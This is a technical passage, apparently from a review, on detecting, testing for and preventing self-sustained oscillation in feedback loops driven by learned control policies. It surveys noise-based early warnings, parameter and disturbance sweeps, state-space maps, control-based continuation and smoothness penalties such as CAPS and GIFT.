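A linear fit gives the distance to the threshold but not whether oscillation will start gradually or abruptly. Large fluctuations give some evidence of which to expect. With a tanh response, the effective gain falls as the swings grow, so large swings fade faster than small ones and are rarer than in a linear loop. If the response steepens with the error, large swings are more common than in a linear loop.

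Lee (2020), in *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics*, used this effect to predict oscillations in laboratory flows from measurements taken entirely before onset. In two of the systems, a loudspeaker added noise of adjustable strength d. At each setting, Lee recorded how often the oscillation had each amplitude a, which gives a probability density P(a). For an oscillator with weak nonlinearity,

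ln P(a) − ln a = constant + (a²/d)(μ/2 + αa²/16 + …)

Here μ is the growth rate of small oscillations, which is negative before onset, and α describes how that rate changes with amplitude. A positive α means an abrupt onset. The right-hand side is a polynomial in a², so ordinary regression gives the coefficients. Lee repeated the regression at several settings, then extrapolated the trends to find where μ reaches zero.

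The first system was a jet of helium and air that pulses by itself above a certain flow speed. Lee measured it at five speeds, with Reynolds numbers up to 755. The model predicted that sustained pulsing would become possible at 758 and unavoidable at 782. The observed values were 757 and 787.

In a second version of the jet, pulsing appeared to start gradually at 592. The model gave the same threshold once Lee allowed for background noise, but it classified the onset as abrupt. Lee suggests that the range where both steady flow and pulsing are possible was too narrow to observe. This result therefore supports the method's estimate of the threshold more than its classification of the onset.

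In a tube where a flame drives sound waves, the model predicted that oscillation would start with the flame 0.269 of the way along the tube, and the observed onset was between 0.267 and 0.273. Just past onset, the model predicted louder sound than Lee measured, possibly because some of the energy went into higher harmonics that the model leaves out.

Lee also adapted the method to a gas-turbine combustor, where natural turbulence replaces the loudspeaker. The noise in a policy that draws its actions at random could serve the same purpose, since the policy's developers know how much it adds. But the basic model assumes a single oscillating mode, and a robot with several flexible joints may have more than one near the threshold. The predictions also rely on short extrapolations. In the first jet, the last measurement was only 4 per cent below the speed at which pulsing became unavoidable.

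### Neural classifiers

One can train a neural network on many simulated systems and apply it to a new one without fitting an equation to that system. Bury and colleagues trained one for systems that change in discrete steps, as sampled control loops do. They generated 50,000 random equations, 10,000 for each of five types of bifurcation, including period doubling and Neimark-Sacker. In some simulations a parameter moved steadily to the bifurcation, and in others it stayed fixed. The network took up to 500 steps as input and gave a probability for each type of bifurcation and for no bifurcation.

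The version trained on the middle portions of the records had an F1 score of 0.66, and the version trained on portions that ran right up to the threshold had a score of 0.85. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. On the simpler question of whether any bifurcation was coming, the two versions scored 0.79 and 0.97.

Bury and colleagues then tested the average of the two versions on an economic model with a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation. The average gave better warnings than variance or correlation at all 25 combinations of noise level and speed of parameter change. In recordings of chick heart cells whose beat began to alternate between long and short intervals, it identified the period doubling in 16 of 23 cases.

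This classifier estimates whether a bifurcation is approaching, not how far away it is. In its fixed-parameter training examples, the largest eigenvalue always had a modulus below 0.8. At g = 0.98, the delayed loop's largest eigenvalue has a modulus of 0.99, so the classifier could signal an approaching bifurcation even if the loop's settings never change.

Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (2023), in *Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, trained a network to recognise which side of a Hopf bifurcation a system is on. Its input is a 64 by 64 grid of arrows showing which way a system with two state variables moves from each point. Moriel and colleagues made all the training grids from one simple oscillator, then stretched and bent them in random ways that didn't change which side of the bifurcation they represented. The network therefore had to rely on features that different systems share, such as whether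 the arrows lead to a point or a closed loop.

On eight sets of noisy test maps, accuracy averaged 87 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a classifier based on Lyapunov exponents. Two of the eight sets came from the training oscillator or warped versions of it. On the other six, accuracy averaged about 84.5 per cent, ranging from 99 per cent on a standard Hopf example to 65 per cent on the Selkov model of sugar metabolism.

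To locate a boundary in an unseen system, Moriel and colleagues ran the network across a grid of parameter settings and looked for where its confidence dropped. This worked on most of the test systems but missed one of the Selkov model's two boundaries, where the network misclassified slow, tight spirals into an equilibrium as limit cycles. A loop just below its threshold moves in the same kind of spiral, so this error is likely to occur where an accurate margin matters most.

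The method handles only two state variables at a time. Moriel and colleagues reached 87 per cent accuracy on a six-variable model of gene regulation by plotting two of its variables, and a robot's state would also have to be reduced to two. The network's categories of rest and oscillation are mutually exclusive, so its output cannot show that both are possible at the same settings.

### When the warning fails

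At a given distance from the threshold, small fluctuations fade at the same rate whether oscillation begins gradually or abruptly, so they don't show how large a push would start a lasting oscillation. Lee's method can distinguish gradual from abrupt onset only if the noise produces swings large enough for the loop's nonlinearity to affect them.

A policy with kinks may give no warning before the loop starts to oscillate. If the eigenvalues jump when the equilibrium crosses a kink, small disturbances fade at a normal rate up to the jump. Bury and colleagues note that variance and correlation can fail as warnings in non-smooth systems.

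Fast changes leave too little time to collect data. An arm that picks up a heavy object may cross the threshold at once, and its earlier log contains no data on the new load. Slower changes can also leave too little time. If g in the delayed loop rises by 0.001 per tick, then once it passes about 0.91, the loop will reach the threshold before one can collect enough data to distinguish the current gain from 1. If g rises a tenth as fast, that point is about 0.97.

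In *Variance-based control of regime shifts*, García Cantú Ros, Fluschnik and Kropp (2014) simulated a controller that acts on such a warning. It pushed a parameter towards a threshold while the variance was low and pulled it back when the variance rose. The system had two resting states, so the danger was a jump between them rather than an oscillation. When the controller computed the variance over the last 10 time units, it reacted too late, and the system jumped and never returned. With a window of 35 units, the system stayed in its original state.

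Standard warning signs also stop working once a loop oscillates. In the combustor that Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied, the correlation between successive readings rose from about 0.8 to nearly 1 as a mild oscillation developed, then stayed there while the fuel mixture approached a second threshold, where the amplitude jumped about fivefold. Most of the other standard measures also levelled off. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a measure based on the shape of the whole spectrum to warn of both the first oscillation and the later jump. A walking robot poses a similar problem, because its normal gait is already a cycle.

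None of these studies tests its method on a learned controller. For a policy in a simulator, developers can compute the eigenvalues directly from the Jacobian, so noise-based estimates would be most useful on real hardware, where load, friction and latency are uncertain.

These estimates are harder to make when the policy keeps learning, because each update changes the loop being measured. If the delayed loop is near g = 0.98 and the policy updates every 200 ticks, no version runs long enough to rule out g = 1. Pooling data across updates gives an average gain, which can look safe even if the latest version is not.

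Learning can also hide a rise in variance. García Cantú Ros and colleagues caution that variance is unreliable when the noise level changes, and many training methods make a policy's actions less random over time. When g rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the variance of the delayed loop grows by a factor of 4.7. If the standard deviation of the nudges falls by slightly more than half at the same time, the variance stays constant while the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02.

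## Tests that search for the onset of oscillation

Estimates based on noise need only a log of normal operation, but they don't show how large a push would start an oscillation or what a sudden change of load would do. An active test changes the loop's settings or state and records what happens. The five kinds of test below range from sweeps that take little effort to methods that add feedback control to the running system.

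### Sweeping one parameter up and down

The tester picks one parameter that could change after deployment, such as the delay, the load, the control rate, or a factor that multiplies every command. The tester runs the loop at one value until it settles, then records the amplitude over the last few cycles. The next run starts in the state where the last one ended, at a slightly higher value. After the run at the highest value, the tester lowers the parameter in the same steps. Plotting amplitude against the parameter gives one curve for each direction. If oscillation starts at one value on the way up and stops at a lower one on the way down, the loop has hysteresis.

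The system's state needs a small perturbation at each new parameter value, because a noise-free simulation can stay at an unstable equilibrium indefinitely. The parameter also has to stay fixed during each run, because drift can produce what looks like hysteresis.

In the Ziegler-Nichols method, the usual way to tune industrial controllers, an engineer slowly raises the gain until the loop begins to oscillate, then uses that gain and the oscillation's frequency to set the controller. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) proposes similar tests for a learned autopilot, using a numerical search to find the largest increase in gain and the longest delay at which the loop stays stable.

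Rico-Martínez, Krischer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Detection of Instabilities*, point out two drawbacks of such sweeps. The loop takes a very long time to settle near the threshold, and if the onset is abrupt, the system jumps far away as soon as the parameter passes the threshold. The experimenter then has to bring the system back before continuing.

If the policy and plant are available as equations, an eigenvalue calculation can show where to centre the sweep. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for 27 networks that fly a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. The networks had one to nine hidden layers and had learned to imitate optimal flights from 200,000 starting states. With no delay, all of them were stable at hover. Izzo and colleagues then increased the delay in the equations until an eigenvalue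 crossed the stability boundary, which happened between 22 and 140 milliseconds.

A network's accuracy did not reliably predict the delay it could tolerate. The three networks with a single hidden layer imitated the optimal flights least accurately but tolerated the longest delays, 134 to 140 milliseconds. Among the deeper networks, one with a mean error of 0.0060 tolerated 24 milliseconds, while one with a larger mean error of 0.0074 tolerated 91. The calculation covers only small deviations from hover, so it does not show how large the oscillation becomes beyond the threshold or whether there is hysteresis.

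A sweep follows a single line through the possible settings, so it can miss combinations that cause oscillation. The tanh loop is steady at a gain of 1.5 without delay, and at a gain of 0.8 with one tick of delay. Sweeping the gain without delay, and then the delay at low gain, would show no oscillation from either change, but the loop oscillates at a gain of 1.5 with one tick of delay. Sweeping the delay in whole ticks is also coarse. At a gain of 0.8, the loop is steady with one tick and oscillates with two, so sweeping the gain at each delay measures the margin more precisely.

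### Sweeping the size of a disturbance

A loop that is steady in every sweep can still start oscillating after a large enough push. To test for this, the tester keeps the settings fixed, lets the loop settle, pushes it, and checks whether it settles again. The tester repeats this with larger pushes until one leaves the loop oscillating. The next push is halfway between the largest that let the loop settle and the smallest that left it oscillating, and the tester keeps halving the range this way. Ten halvings narrow it about a thousandfold.

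In the amplitude equation with an abrupt onset, at μ = −0.1, this procedure would converge on 0.34, the amplitude of the unstable cycle. A run that starts very close to this amplitude stays near the cycle for a while before the oscillation dies out or grows, so the recording also shows the cycle's shape and period.

On real hardware, noise makes the limit less sharp. Barton (2015), in *Control-based continuation*, used feedback to hold a shaken mass on springs exactly on such an unstable cycle, then switched the feedback off. Out of 40 releases, 8 ended in a large oscillation and 32 in a small one. These counts contradict a figure caption in the paper, which describes the two outcomes as about equally likely. A tester should therefore repeat each push close to the limit and report the share of runs that escape.

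A push can change a test's result over a wide range of settings. Lee, Barton and Renson (2020), in *Reduced-order modelling of flutter oscillations using normal forms and scientific machine learning*, simulated a wing section that can flutter, meaning it heaves and twists in a self-sustaining cycle. A stable flutter cycle already existed at an airspeed of 15 metres per second, but the steady state lost its stability only above 18. In an upward sweep without pushes, the wing would have stayed steady throughout that range.

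Something similar may explain a result in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019). A network of the kind that Izzo and colleagues studied had a calculated delay limit of 63.8 milliseconds at hover. In tests with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds, control got worse as the delay grew, and at 36 milliseconds the quadrotor could neither follow its path nor hover at the end. It may have reached the hover point with more speed or tilt than the controller could correct with that delay. Effects missing from the linear calculation could also have caused the failure. Testing a range of disturbance sizes at 36 milliseconds would help distinguish between these explanations.

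The test's main weakness is that each limit applies only to pushes in one direction. A robot arm may recover from a large push on the elbow but not from a small one that moves the elbow and shoulder in opposite directions. The cycles that Andrievsky and colleagues call hidden are even harder to find, because a push reveals one only if it happens to move the state into that cycle's basin of attraction.

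### Mapping the state space

A test can start the loop from every point on a grid instead of pushing it in a few directions. Nasir and Zenati use such runs to make two maps, one showing how fast neighbouring runs separate and the other showing where runs end up.

The first map uses the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For a starting state s₀ and a horizon of T steps, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. The exponent is

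σ(s₀) = (1/T) · ln √λmax(JᵀJ)

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The square root is the greatest factor by which a small deviation from s₀ can grow in T steps. In practice, Nasir and Zenati estimate J from the final states of neighbouring grid points. Two starts that are 0.01 apart and end up 1 apart after 20 steps give a value of ln(100)/20, or about 0.23. Starts on opposite sides of a basin's edge end far apart, so the edge appears on the map as a ridge of high values. Nasir and Zenati expect a safe policy to have such ridges around obstacles. They average σ over all safe cells next to an obstacle and call the result mean boundary repulsion (MBR).

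The second map is a histogram h of final states from many random starts. Two scores compare its peaks outside the goal with the highest value inside the goal, h_goal. The aggregated spurious attractor strength is

ASAS = Σ h(p) / h_goal

where the sum covers every local peak p outside the goal that is at least a chosen fraction α of h_goal. A peak can also consist of runs that are still on their way. The temporally aware version, TASAS, therefore starts new runs from each peak, measures the share E(p) that reaches the goal, and reduces the peak's weight accordingly:

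TASAS = Σ h(p)·(1 − E(p)) / h_goal

Nasir and Zenati trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible move, in three 2D grid worlds with obstacles. Each cell of the table gives MBR, ASAS and TASAS, in that order.

| Training episodes | Simple Wall | Scattered Blocks | U-Shape Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 / 21.1 / 21.0 | 0.085 / 516 / 516 | 0.010 / 82.6 / 82.6 |
| 150 | 0.090 / 0.74 / 0.15 | 0.090 / 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.096 / 1.29 / 1.29 |
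| 750 | 0.106 / 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.110 / 0.77 / 0.22 | 0.091 / 1.98 / 1.98 |
| 1,200 | 0.099 / 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.081 / 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.091 / 1.23 / 0.07 |

The attractor scores separate untrained policies from trained ones. In the U-Shape Trap, the ASAS after 1,200 episodes was 1.23, which would count as a critical lack of robustness on Nasir and Zenati's scale. But the TASAS was 0.07, which shows that most runs at those peaks were still heading for the goal. The remaining 0.06 in Scattered Blocks points to a small but persistent trap. MBR is less informative, since in Scattered Blocks it was slightly higher before training than after 1,200 episodes.

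Nasir and Zenati then tested three published policies for standard continuous tasks. Two scored zero on both ASAS and TASAS: one drives a car out of a valley by rocking back and forth, and the other balances a pendulum. The third, which lands a spacecraft, scored 3.9038 on both. The equal scores mean that no run restarted from a significant peak reached the landing pad in the time allowed. The map showed two bright arms leading away from the pad, which they describe as looping patterns and persistent traps. According to them, looking at reward alone would not have revealed this flaw.

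The evidence for that last point is incomplete. Nasir and Zenati describe the three policies as high-performing but report no rewards for them. Their map varies only the lander's position and sets the other six state variables, which cover speeds, angle and leg contact, to zero. The standard task releases the lander near the top of the screen with a random push, so many starts on the map may be unlike any in training. A lander that comes to rest beside the pad without looping would also produce a peak outside the goal.

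A histogram of final states is poor at distinguishing a trap from a cycle. Suppose half of all runs reach a single goal cell and the other half get stuck in one other cell. The two peaks are equal, so ASAS is 1. If the second half instead end up on a cycle spread evenly over 50 cells, each of those cells holds only 1 per cent of the runs. With α = 0.1, a peak needs 5 per cent of the runs to count, so ASAS is 0 even though half the runs never reach the goal.

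A cycle that passes through the goal causes a different mistake. At g = 1.02, the delayed tanh loop repeats the errors 0.28, 0.14, −0.14, −0.28, −0.14 and 0.14. If the goal is any error of magnitude below 0.2 and runs end equally often at each point of the cycle, ASAS is 1. But every run restarted at 0.28 or −0.28 enters the goal one tick later and counts as having escaped, so TASAS is zero, the score of a perfect policy. Recording the last few dozen states of each run, not just the final one, avoids both mistakes. In a deterministic grid world, following each run until it revisits a cell shows exactly whether it settles or cycles.

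The exponent map also limits how fast runs can separate. If σ is at most σmax throughout a convex region, the gap between two runs that start there grows by a factor of at most e^(σmax·T) in T steps. For the pendulum, with σmax = 0.7158 and T = 20, Nasir and Zenati conclude that two runs stay within 0.05 of each other if they start less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. That exponent implies growth by a factor of 1.6 million in 20 steps, or one second. The benchmark limits the pendulum's speed to 8 radians per second, so neighbouring runs can't get more than a few tens of units apart in that time, and no practical grid is fine enough to measure such growth. If 0.7158 is really a rate per second, the runs can start about 0.024 apart, which would make the guarantee useful. Even then, it wouldn't rule out oscillation, because two runs on the same stable cycle can stay close together forever.

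The number of runs needed for a map rises steeply with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per variable, two variables need 10,000 starts and the lander's eight need 10¹⁶. At a million runs a second, the full lander map would take about 300 years. Two-dimensional slices need far fewer runs but can miss a basin that lies outside them. As with rare failures in test episodes, the number of random starts needed to hit a basin depends on the share of the sampled region that it fills, regardless of the number of variables. But random starts don't show where the basin's edge is.

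### Control-based continuation

Sweeps and maps record what the loop does by itself, so they show unstable cycles only indirectly. Control-based continuation measures these cycles by adding a second feedback controller to the running system. In Barton's version, the added force is

u = K(x* − x) + D(ẋ* − ẋ)

where x is the measured motion, x* is a target motion, and K and D are gains. The experimenter adjusts the target until the system follows it without any help. At that point u is zero, so the motion is one that the original system could also produce. The added feedback only stops small disturbances from carrying the system away.

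The amplitude equation shows how the search works. At μ = −0.1, the experimenter adds a feedback term, 0.5(r* − r), which pulls the amplitude r towards a target r*. With a target of 0.30, the amplitude settles at 0.286 and the feedback pushes it outwards. With a target of 0.36, it settles at 0.376 and the feedback pushes it inwards. With a target of 0.336, the amplitude settles at the target and the feedback is zero, so this is the amplitude of the unstable cycle. The experimenter then changes μ slightly and repeats the search, starting from the last target. This traces the unstable cycle to μ = −0.25, where it meets the stable one.

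Such a meeting point is called a fold, and simple parameter steps fail there because no nearby cycle exists at the next value. *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics* (Raze, Abeloos and Kerschen, 2024) describes the standard remedy, which is to step a fixed distance along the curve and let the parameter turn back where the curve does. Barton instead set the amplitude of the motion and measured how strongly he had to shake the rig to produce it. This avoids the problem because amplitude keeps rising along the curve even where the shaking strength turns back.

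Barton's rig was a mass on low-friction bearings with springs at right angles to its motion. He made 41 continuation runs at shaking frequencies from 2.2 to 3.2 Hz and combined them to map the surface of stable and unstable cycles, including its folds. Earlier experiments had applied the method to a shaken pendulum, devices that harvest energy from vibration, and oscillators with impacts.

The added feedback hides whether a cycle would be stable without it. To find out, Barton disturbed the motion with random noise and fitted a linear model to the deviations over each period. The model separates the feedback's effect from the system's own response and gives the factor by which a deviation would grow per period without the feedback. This factor passed through 1 close to the folds, as theory requires, and three repeated runs agreed well. Stronger noise made the estimates more consistent, but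 noise that is too strong would introduce nonlinear effects. Without such a model, the method can miss a period-doubling bifurcation, because the measured curve doesn't turn back at one.

The original form of the search needs derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy measurements. Suppose each amplitude reading has an error of 0.01. A slope estimated from two readings can be wrong by 0.2 if the settings are 0.1 apart, and by 2 if they are 0.01 apart. Smaller steps therefore make the estimate worse in an experiment, although they help in a computer calculation. Raze and colleagues review several methods that need no derivatives and add one that can still follow a curve around a fold. They tested the methods on an electronic oscillator and a thin clamped plate.

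In *Numerical Continuation in Nonlinear Experiments using Local Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), Renson, Sieber and colleagues fitted a smooth statistical surface to the readings and took derivatives from the surface. Their rig was a steel beam, clamped at one end, with two springs at its tip. After 25 initial readings, the algorithm found a fold on the fitted surface, then took each new reading where it would affect the estimated fold most. This let them follow the fold across frequencies while the experiment was running.

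The fold curve showed a third fold above a force of about 2.1 newtons, and at 2.9 newtons the beam had a branch of large vibrations disconnected from the main one. An ordinary frequency sweep that starts on the main branch never reaches these dangerous vibrations. The method was not fully reliable, because the algorithm often jumped between parts of the fold curve that were close together. Renson and colleagues then had to restart it to capture the missing part.

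An external shaker sets the period in all these rigs, but an oscillating policy sets its own, so the target can drift out of step with the motion. Lee and colleagues define the target as a closed curve in the plane of two measured variables, so the comparison doesn't involve time. In their simulated wing, the added feedback made the unstable flutter cycles stable, and the resulting diagram was indistinguishable from the uncontrolled model's. In *Theoretical analysis of a derivative free control based continuation algorithm*, Gourc, Caron and colleagues (2025) instead use a phase-locked loop, a circuit or program that adjusts the target's frequency until it matches the motion. They derive tuning rules that don't depend on the system, but their analysis assumes weak nonlinearity and nearly sinusoidal motion. They also cite an experiment that followed the flutter cycles of a real aerofoil in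 a wind tunnel.

For a learned policy, one would test the whole closed loop and add the force to the policy's commands. This test is worthwhile mainly on hardware, because in a simulator one can set the state directly and solve for the cycle with standard continuation software.

### Steering an experiment to its own bifurcation

Rico-Martínez and colleagues automated the search for the threshold. Their program fits a simple model to the latest measurements, calculates the parameter value at which that model would bifurcate, moves the parameter towards that value, and repeats. This brings the system to its bifurcation and holds it there, without the long waits of a sweep.

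One program searched for the onset of period doubling in an electronic circuit built to follow the Rössler equations, a standard example of chaos. The circuit's period doubles when a parameter a reaches about 0.335. In one run, the program started in the chaotic regime at a = 0.42 and got close to the threshold after about 70 cycles, which took under a minute. Fifteen runs from different starts all converged, with a mean of 0.331 and a standard deviation of 0.008. With only one of the three variables measured, five runs averaged 0.324. The program also traced the boundary between the two regimes by repeating the search at different values of a second parameter.

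As the circuit settles near the threshold, successive readings become nearly identical and no longer contain enough information to fit the model. A bad fit then moves the parameter far from the threshold, and the search has to start again. Rico-Martínez and colleagues added random variation to the parameter to keep the readings informative, which limits the precision, and set hard bounds on the parameter's range. The test's feedback calculation also caused a delay of up to a tenth of a cycle, which often spoiled the result until they applied each correction from the previous model before updating the model. On a robot, the bounds would have to exclude any setting where an oscillation could cause damage.

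### Published bifurcation diagrams

Non-exhaustive literature searches found no published bifurcation diagram of a trained deep control policy. The closest work is the delay calculations of Izzo and colleagues, which locate the threshold for each network but don't follow the oscillation beyond it.

Other studies include some parts of such a test. *Embedding bifurcations into pneumatic artificial muscle* (2023) includes a diagram for a physical closed loop with a trained component. An air-driven muscle does most of the computation by moving, and training sets only how its signals are read out. The load rose from 100 to 250 newtons in increments of 5, with 2,000 time steps at each load, and the behaviour switched during the increase. *Models of benthic bipedalism* (2020) gives a diagram for a model of an underwater walker and compares it with a gait learned by reinforcement learning, but the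 diagram holds the foot angle and torque fixed.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, looked for fixed points in walking policies with memory. Fragile policies had more fixed points with unstable directions and balanced worse when told to stand still. Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild, in *Performance Assessment of an Extremum Seeking Controller Using Continuation Methods*, applied numerical continuation to an adaptive controller that does not use a model of the plant. The same analysis could in principle be applied to a smooth policy in a differentiable simulator.

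### A test plan for the delayed tanh loop

The tanh loop with one tick of delay is a good trial for these tests because its threshold, g = 1, is known. The table also gives the expected results for a loop that has the same threshold but an abrupt onset. The response of this second loop steepens as x + x³/3 before it levels off.

| Step | Settings | Runs × ticks | tanh response | Steepening response |
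|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse sweep | g from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, starting error 0.1 | 11 × 1,000 | settles at 0.9; amplitude 0.64 at 1.1 | settles at 0.9; large oscillation at 1.1 |
| Fine sweep, up and down | g from 0.95 to 1.05 and back in steps of 0.01, with a push of 0.01 each time | 21 × 2,000 | small oscillation from 1.01, with almost the same curve both ways | jump at 1.01; oscillation continues below 1 on the way down |
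| Disturbance sweep | g = 0.98, nine sizes from 0.05 to 20 in two directions | 18 × 2,000 | every run settles | larger pushes start a lasting oscillation |
| State map | g = 0.98, 41 × 41 starts between −2 and 2 | 1,681 × 2,000 | a single basin | an oval basin around zero |
| Continuation | follow the cycle as g changes | a few calculations per setting | the cycle shrinks to zero at g = 1 | an unstable cycle leads from g = 1 back to a fold |

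The best measure of amplitude in the sweeps is √2 times the root-mean-square error over the last 60 ticks. The largest single reading is less reliable because the cycle takes only six ticks, so that reading can fall 13 per cent short of the true peak. In the fine sweep, the squared amplitude is 0.040 at g = 1.01, 0.080 at 1.02 and 0.121 at 1.03. These values lie on a nearly straight line that reaches zero at g = 1. This locates the threshold more precisely than the step size and indicates that the oscillation grows gradually from zero.

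At exactly g = 1.00, even the tanh loop gives different amplitudes in the two directions. After 2,000 ticks, the amplitude is about 0.010 on the way up, left over from the push, and 0.044 on the way down, because the oscillation from the previous setting dies out very slowly at the threshold. The gap shrinks in longer runs, with amplitudes of 0.008 and 0.014 after 20,000 ticks, so it is not hysteresis. In the steepening loop, the oscillation below the threshold would persist in longer runs.

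The disturbance sweep needs two directions because the state consists of two successive errors. With the steepening response at g = 0.98, the limit is a wave of amplitude 0.29. Two equal errors reach this limit at about 0.25 each, but errors of opposite sign reach it at 0.14. A tester who tried only equal errors would overestimate the safe disturbance by three quarters. The state map shows the same limit as an oval, with its short axis in the direction of opposite errors.

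At fifty ticks a second, the fine sweep takes 14 minutes on real hardware and the disturbance sweep takes 12 minutes. The state map would take almost 19 hours, so it belongs in a simulator. The continuation step, which solves for two successive errors that recur after six ticks, also belongs there. For the steepening response, it gives unstable cycles with amplitudes of 0.20 at g = 0.99 and 0.29 at g = 0.98. In most sampled loops, the cycle doesn't last a whole number of ticks, so the calculation has to follow a closed curve of states instead of six separate points.

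## Training and proof methods that rule oscillation out

Some training methods make oscillation less likely by making a policy respond more gently or by keeping its runs close together. These methods don't rule oscillation out, though a mathematical proof can do so for one model of the plant and one set of starting states.

### Penalties on abrupt actions

Learned policies can oscillate even in very simple tasks. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained agents to bring a single number to a goal, where each action moved the number by the commanded amount. This task is the simplified elbow without delay, whose ideal gain is 1. The agents learned to push almost as hard as possible in one direction or the other, so their actions kept oscillating around the goal.

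Mysore and colleagues' remedy, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

λ_T·‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S·‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here s̄_t is a random state close to s_t, and each λ sets the strength of its penalty. The first term discourages changes in action from one tick to the next. The second discourages different actions in similar states, which limits the policy's slope and therefore the gain of the loop.

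In tests of CAPS, a real quadrotor drone had to turn at the rates a pilot requested. Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, was trained with a reward designed for smooth control, but it could still overheat a drone's motors.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, tuned by hand | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight, best version | 5.19 | 22.87 |
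| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent larger. CAPS policies were also slower to reach their goals on simulated pendulum and landing tasks. A gentler response is slower because it corrects less of the error on each tick. For the elbow, an error falls below a tenth of its original size in two ticks with a gain of 0.8, but takes eleven with a gain of 0.2.

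Later methods mainly changed which states count as similar. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) describes ASAP, which treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. Part of the network predicts the next action from the previous state, and training penalises the policy for departing from that prediction. The penalty is therefore larger for a reaction to noise than for a change that was predictable from the previous state. Another term, from a method called Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the action's rate of change, so the penalty is large for a zigzag and zero for a steady ramp.

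The prediction term can't detect every oscillation. In a noise-free loop, the previous state determines the next action even on a limit cycle, so the predictor can learn the cycle. Only the Grad-CAPS term then discourages it.

Kwak and Hwang measured smoothness with a score that weights each frequency in the action signal by its amplitude, with lower scores meaning smoother control. Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the score by an average of 43.3 per cent for PPO and 27.9 per cent for SAC. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score under PPO fell by 89.5 per cent, but the average reward also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang attribute the lower reward to too much smoothing where the robot needs rapid changes, although the reward varied so much that chance could explain the drop. CAPS reduced Hopper's reward further, to 2,362. In a simulated reaching task with a Franka arm, ASAP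 cut the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres, so smoother control can also be more accurate.

In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) directly penalise the policy's slope ∂π/∂s while training a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements. With a standard network, the penalty reduced the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz from 8.8 to 2.1 per cent for walking and from 26.6 to 4.0 per cent for a backflip. They also tried the more common method, which lowers the reward whenever successive actions differ. Its strongest setting produced smooth walking but prevented the humanoid from learning the backflip.

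Smoothing the commands of a finished policy is riskier. When Mysore and colleagues added standard filters to a policy trained on the single-number task, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. A filter delays the policy's response, and the policy had not trained with that delay. Suppose the elbow carries out the average of the last N commands. Its stability limit then falls from a gain of 2 to

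N·(1 − cos(π/N))

For N = 5 this is about 0.95, so a policy with a gain of 1.2 settles without the filter and oscillates with it.

None of these penalties accounts for the plant's stability limit. With a gain of 0.5, the tanh loop settles when the delay is two ticks but oscillates when it is three, although the policy's slope is the same. Too small a slope can also be dangerous, as with the inverted pendulum. Song and colleagues avoided this problem in their constrained PPO policy by deriving the slope limit from a model of the plant.

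### Fine-tuning towards one good run

GIFT, the fine-tuning method of Young and Pugeault, tries to make the whole motion repeatable. It starts with a trained policy and has three steps:

1. Run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, without random actions. Keep the observations from the run with the highest total reward as the reference trajectory.
2. Replace the task's reward. At each step, find the point on the reference trajectory closest to the current observation and take the point after it as the target. If the next observation is a distance d from this target, the reward is 1/(1 + κ²d²), with κ² = 17/3.
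3. Continue training the policy on this substitute reward alone.

The substitute reward is 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. It depends on every observed variable, so the humanoid can no longer move its limbs freely without losing reward.

The table shows the original task's reward and the largest Lyapunov exponent before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | SAC reward | SAC exponent | PPO reward | PPO exponent |
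|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 | 961 → 904 | 0.046 → 0.053 |
| Walker Run | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 | 656 → 635 | 0.107 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Humanoid Walk | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 | 12 → 8 | 0.010 → 0.006 |

The clearest success is SAC on Humanoid Walk. An error of 10⁻⁴ grows to a size of 1 in about 48 steps at the original exponent, but would take about 2,700 steps at the new one, which is longer than the episode. The new exponent is still positive, but smaller than the bias expected in an estimate from a 1,000-step run.

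Young and Pugeault write that GIFT reduces the exponent about tenfold for both algorithms without harming performance. This is roughly right for SAC, where the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56. For PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose slightly, from 0.0455 to 0.0526, though the confidence intervals overlap. PPO's reward also fell on all three humanoid tasks. The original PPO policies had already failed at these tasks, so even the best of their 128 runs was probably a poor reference, and fine-tuning would then reward the policy for repeating a failure more consistently.

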